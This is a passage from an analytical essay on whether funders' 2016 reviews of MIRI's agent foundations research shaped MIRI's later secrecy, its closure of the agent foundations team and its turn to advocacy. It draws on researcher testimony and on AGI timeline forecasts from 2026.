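Several of these explanations could be true at once, and one can lead to another, as when people leave because the work has stalled. Separating them still matters because each implies something different about what MIRI would have done if nobody had reviewed its papers.

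### The order of events

MIRI hired more people to work on agent foundations after the reviews. In 2017, a commenter on Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* noted that Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat had all joined MIRI since the 2016 grant, and all three worked on agent foundations. If the reviews had persuaded MIRI, it would probably have cut the work within a year or so.

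In early 2017, soon after the verdict, MIRI began its undisclosed programme, and it later set out to hire software engineers for it. The programme's main aim was to replace gradient descent, which took MIRI further from the machine learning research the advisers favoured, even though the change could look like a response to their doubts that MIRI's mathematics would apply to practical systems.

Jessica Taylor (2021) describes a different trigger in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Taylor was a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 and co-authored the online learning paper and *Logical Induction*. She remembers a conference at Asilomar in early 2017 where another attendee remarked on a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently convincing people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and of the Center for Applied Rationality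 (CFAR) were among those whose forecasts got shorter, and Taylor says this led MIRI to become very secretive about its research. MIRI also dates the start of the secrecy to early 2017 and says its senior staff had come to expect AI sooner.

MIRI had also changed its main activity several times before any funder reviewed its papers. Around 2003 it gave up the assumption that a more intelligent machine would be more moral and turned to alignment. From about 2006 it concentrated on building a community, and in 2013 it switched to mathematics. With changes this frequent, one could easily follow a bad review without being caused by it.

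MIRI turned to public advocacy much later. In 2021 a commenter replying to Taylor's post complained that MIRI could not decide whether it was an advocacy group or a research group. Another replied that it was "not even close" to an advocacy group, since it had said almost nothing for four years. Between the reviews and the turn to advocacy, MIRI's largest research programme failed and language models became much more capable. Either event explains the change more naturally than a verdict from 2016 does.

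### Where MIRI went

MIRI's changes mostly went against what its critics had asked for. The advisers wanted more research on real machine learning systems, but MIRI had largely set aside its 2016 agenda for such research by the end of 2017. Open Philanthropy wanted a case for the research that outsiders could evaluate more easily, but MIRI stopped publishing most new results.

When MIRI ended its support for the agent foundations team, it went further than its critics had asked. Dewey, the most careful of them, had recommended that MIRI's HRAD work continue at about its existing size.

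A few outsiders did point toward policy. Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that the way to deal with reckless developers was to stop them. Dewey wrote in 2017 that his disagreement with MIRI might partly concern how far to address AI risk through "strategy, policy, and outreach" instead of technical research. He did not pursue the question or say which side MIRI was on. In the comments, a machine learning researcher doubted that either HRAD or Christiano's approach could produce safe systems that kept up with unsafe ones, and concluded that solving global coordination was crucial.

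That comment is close to the position MIRI adopted six years later, but there is no sign that MIRI got the position from it. Soares and Yudkowsky came to that position because they lost hope in all technical work, including the kind their critics were doing.

### Whether money forced the decision

Funders' doubts could have limited MIRI's work by reducing its funding, even if they changed no one's mind. In the two years after the verdict, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $1.25 million less than the most it had considered giving. The difference may have delayed a few hires, but other donors gave MIRI far more than that amount in 2017 alone, and Open Philanthropy's later grants were much larger.

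Money is a more plausible cause after 2021. Open Philanthropy's largest grant covered 2020 and 2021, and MIRI seems to have received no award of similar size afterward. MIRI's spending fell, and in 2023 research stopped being its top priority. However, six months after closing the team, MIRI still had more than two years of reserves, so it could have paid a few mathematicians if its leaders had wanted to.

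The doubts affected the researchers more than they affected MIRI. When the researchers sought their own funding in 2024, they found relatively little. If funders had been eager to support agent foundations, MIRI might have found it easier to keep the team as a separately funded group, an option its leaders considered and rejected. MIRI has not said that money influenced that decision.

### What the people involved have said

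Taylor's post is the most detailed account by a former researcher of MIRI in the year after the verdict. It is mainly about the harm that she and others suffered rather than MIRI's strategy, and she doesn't cite the funder's review as a cause of anything. She describes a workplace reorganised around the belief that AI was close. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and to discuss their projects with an executive who could put people with similar projects in touch. Colleagues tried hard to convince her that AI would come soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about it. People also discouraged her from writing a planned blog post that estimated when AI would be developed.

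Taylor says these changes influenced her later decisions. MIRI had not made clear why two researchers who co-wrote its machine learning agenda left in 2017, but her account suggests that disagreements over forecasts and secrecy were a large part of why she did. If so, the loss of staff and the shorter forecasts were connected. The forecasts changed how MIRI worked, which probably helped drive out Taylor, who disagreed with them, and the agenda shrank after she left.

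She also recalls people saying that much of MIRI's advantage was that its researchers were "actually trying" and others weren't. She thinks such beliefs make a group more insular and less likely to learn from other sources. This would help explain how reviews by academics could have little effect, though MIRI's leaders did reply to them in detail.

Soares answered that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in places. She had described him as saying that "we" must create a human emulation using nanotechnology designed by an AI. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he was not very confident in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. He recalled regularly having such miscommunications with her. He chose not to go through her claims one by one, so he neither confirmed nor denied what she wrote about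 forecasts and secrecy. Her account of the order of events is more reliable than her reports of particular conversations, because MIRI's own publications mostly support it.

Other people at MIRI have given reasons for the later changes, and none of them cited the reviews. Demski described the closure as part of the change of strategy. Rob Bensinger said that the leaders lacked hope in the research. In 2022 a staff member explained that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past research had failed and knew of no new direction they wanted to lead. On this account, the failure of the research led fairly directly to the outreach, because the two men had fewer other good uses for their time and were free to explain their views in writing.

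Pride probably doesn't explain this silence about the reviewers, because MIRI's leaders have admitted a lot in public, including that two of the reviewed papers were not compelling on their own and that their largest programme had failed. If they had thought the reviewers changed their minds, they might well have said so. But in 2012 they conceded points about the organisation and almost nothing about the ideas behind it, so they could have absorbed a criticism of their central ideas slowly, without noticing where it came from. The testimony makes it unlikely that the reviews were a conscious reason for the change, but it doesn't rule out that they had some influence.

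### How MIRI answered its critics

MIRI's staff knew the objections and were willing to send readers to them. Besides publishing forecasts and replying to the reviews, Soares answered Dewey's post in the comments. He said that MIRI and Open Philanthropy were in "ongoing discussion" about it and hoped to make some of those conversations public. In November 2020 someone started a LessWrong thread called *Critiques of the Agent Foundations agenda?*, which linked to Dewey's post, and a MIRI employee contributed a list of critiques.

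MIRI was much worse at explaining itself. In his September 2016 replies, Soares promised to write about three subjects:

- the two disagreements he thought explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers';
- why the research mattered even if people built tools instead of agents;
- why MIRI was pursuing the problem of self-reference in particular.

He planned a series of posts based on his notes from conversations with the funder, but it does not seem to have appeared in that form. His 2018 update included some of the material, but readers were still confused afterward. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, began a summary of the public debate by saying that it was "not even clear what the disagreement is about".

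When Rice and Manheim turned that summary into a paper two years later, they quoted four statements by MIRI's researchers and staff to document the argument from deconfusion. One was from the email Yudkowsky wrote before the 2016 reviews, and another was a comment Soares left under Dewey's post. These two were public only because a funder had asked MIRI to explain itself or had criticised it. The clearest effect of the criticism on MIRI was that its leaders wrote down reasons that people had until then mostly heard in conversation.

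#### Whether the argument changed

The argument for HRAD also became easier to defend over time. Dewey had criticised the search for a complete theory of reasoning, and the argument from deconfusion doesn't need one. MIRI made the deconfusion argument prominent only in 2018, a year after Dewey's post, so it may have turned to that argument because of his criticism.

Outside criticism probably didn't cause the change, at least in substance. Before any reviewer had reported, Yudkowsky had written that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity". Dewey may have given MIRI a reason to say this more often and to name it, but the idea didn't come from him.

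The restated argument also drew criticism. Rice and Manheim distinguish precise theories from imprecise ones. Engineers can build several further layers of theory or machinery on a precise theory, as they do with physics. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy that helps with the case at hand. The researcher Rohin Shah argued that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise, and that an imprecise theory is too far removed from a working AI system to make it safe. Richard Ngo pointed out that people studying the safety of machine learning were also becoming less confused, so HRAD might not be the best way to become less confused. Dewey's objection no longer applied once MIRI gave up the demand for a complete theory, but MIRI's research became harder to tell apart from its rivals'.

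### Whether MIRI came round to the advisers' view

In 2016 the advisers thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In 2024 MIRI's leaders no longer expected the work to produce significant results in time. These sound like the same reason, so a critic could fairly ask whether MIRI took eight years to accept it.

Rice and Manheim give a way to compare the two. They write the case for making HRAD a priority as a logical formula, which in symbols is

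$$S \wedge \neg M \wedge \bigl(I \vee (F \wedge U) \vee P\bigr).$$

Here $S$ means that AI safety matters, and $M$ means that machine learning safety research is promising. $I$ means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align an advanced system. $F$ means that people can find a precise theory, and $U$ means that they could use it for alignment. $P$ means that people can find a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent. The case holds if $S$ is true, $M$ is false, and at least one of the three options in the large brackets is true.

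The advisers rejected the case mainly because of $M$. They thought other research, much of it on machine learning, was more likely to make AI safe. They also doubted $U$, because they did not expect practical systems to run into the problems MIRI was solving. MIRI never came to agree with them about $M$. By 2024 its leaders were more pessimistic about aligning machine learning systems than they had been in 2016. They had also lost hope that a useful theory would arrive in time, which the formula leaves out, since $F$ covers only whether people can find the theory and not when. Both sides ended up rejecting the case for HRAD, the advisers because they thought people could probably manage without the theory, and MIRI because it thought people needed the theory but would not get it.

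Two things MIRI said in 2016 also count against the idea that the criticism influenced it later. Soares told the advisers that he thought they agreed on how likely people were, by default, to understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems. He disagreed with them about whether failing to understand it would be fatal and whether MIRI could make understanding more likely. MIRI had announced its machine learning agenda four months before Open Philanthropy published its verdict, so it didn't need the advisers to tell it that short timelines called for different research.

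Taylor recalls MIRI's leaders saying in 2017 that AGI was probably less than 20 years away, which is almost exactly the advisers' window. MIRI's published view that year was less definite. If the leaders had accepted the advisers' reasoning, they would have had reason to wind down agent foundations then. Instead, they kept it for another seven years and added a second theoretical programme.

None of this quite rules out an influence. Christiano and others connected with the funder talked to MIRI for years, and ideas can spread without anyone keeping a record. Bensinger's remark about lack of hope suggests that the leaders had come to doubt the research itself as well as their chances of meeting the deadline. If the critics had a delayed effect, it was probably on the leaders' doubts about the research. But the leaders had also watched their own attempts fail, which is a simpler explanation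 for their loss of hope than the reviewers' criticism.

### How the twenty-year condition stands in 2026

The advisers' condition has two parts, and the one about deep learning has held so far, since the leading AI systems of 2026 all use it. The part about the date is not yet settled, because the period it covers ends in 2036.

The July 2026 list of AGI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%, so the dates would be later without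 that assumption.

The two forecasts use different definitions, and neither matches Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. The institute's requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI system could transform society without meeting it. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Still, one forecast date falls about four years inside the advisers' window and the other more than ten years outside it. The condition looks considerably more likely to be met than it must have in 2016, but nobody can yet say that it has been.

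If the institute's experts are right, agent foundations would have had more than two decades from 2024 to produce results, and MIRI's stated reason for closing the team would look like a mistake. If the Metaculus forecast is right, MIRI and the advisers were both correct that the theory would come too late, though they would still disagree about whether anything else could work.

Some of the researchers now accept a version of the condition. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat have regrouped at Resolution, an organisation that focuses on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says that this work is unlikely to be very useful if someone develops superintelligence soon. He thinks the same is true of "most AI safety work", and that delaying or stopping the race is generally more important than technical research. His argument is broader than that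 of the advisers, who had used short timelines as a reason to prefer machine learning research over MIRI's.

### Effects on donors, recruits and rival research

Criticism can affect an organisation's donors without changing its leaders' minds. Several people commenting on the post by Dewey, who thought MIRI's research had a 10% chance of being very helpful, called it one of the most useful introductions to MIRI's work they had read. Another asked where someone who disagreed with HRAD but cared about AI safety should give instead. The replies suggested a fund for the far future and two university research centres, Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. We can't tell from one exchange how much money moved, but a funder's critique could redirect donors who had never read a MIRI paper.

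The reviews' effect on recruitment is harder to see. MIRI kept hiring researchers after the verdict, but the reviews may have put off some of the machine learning researchers Open Philanthropy hoped to bring into the field, who would have found better-funded safety work elsewhere. However, these researchers had shown little interest in HRAD even before the reviews.

The growth of the rival approach may have mattered more. Dewey was much more enthusiastic about funding other technical work than about funding HRAD. Ngo, in *What just happened?*, argues that researchers working on what he calls "pragmatic alignment" played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies push toward AGI "under the banner of safety". If he is right, the critics contributed indirectly to the end of agent foundations by directing money and talent to research that helped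 make AI more capable. AI then advanced faster than MIRI had expected, and MIRI gave this as a reason to stop.

Each step in that argument is debatable. Ngo favours agent foundations, and large companies had commercial reasons to build more capable systems regardless of what a charity funded. Open Philanthropy had said before the verdict that it wanted to fund machine learning research, so it did not need to dislike MIRI's papers to support that work. The reviews were at most one of several reasons for a choice that it would probably have made anyway.

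The new team at Resolution has also taken up an idea from the debate over Dewey's post. In 2017, the machine learning researcher who had called for global coordination suggested that people might first build limited AI systems that learn from humans, then use them to make much faster progress on HRAD than MIRI could. Gillen says the team joined partly for the chance to speed up research with AI, though he isn't sure how much it will help. He also worries that research on automation could make AI more capable and so reduce the time left. MIRI cited the same danger in 2018 to explain why it kept its results private.
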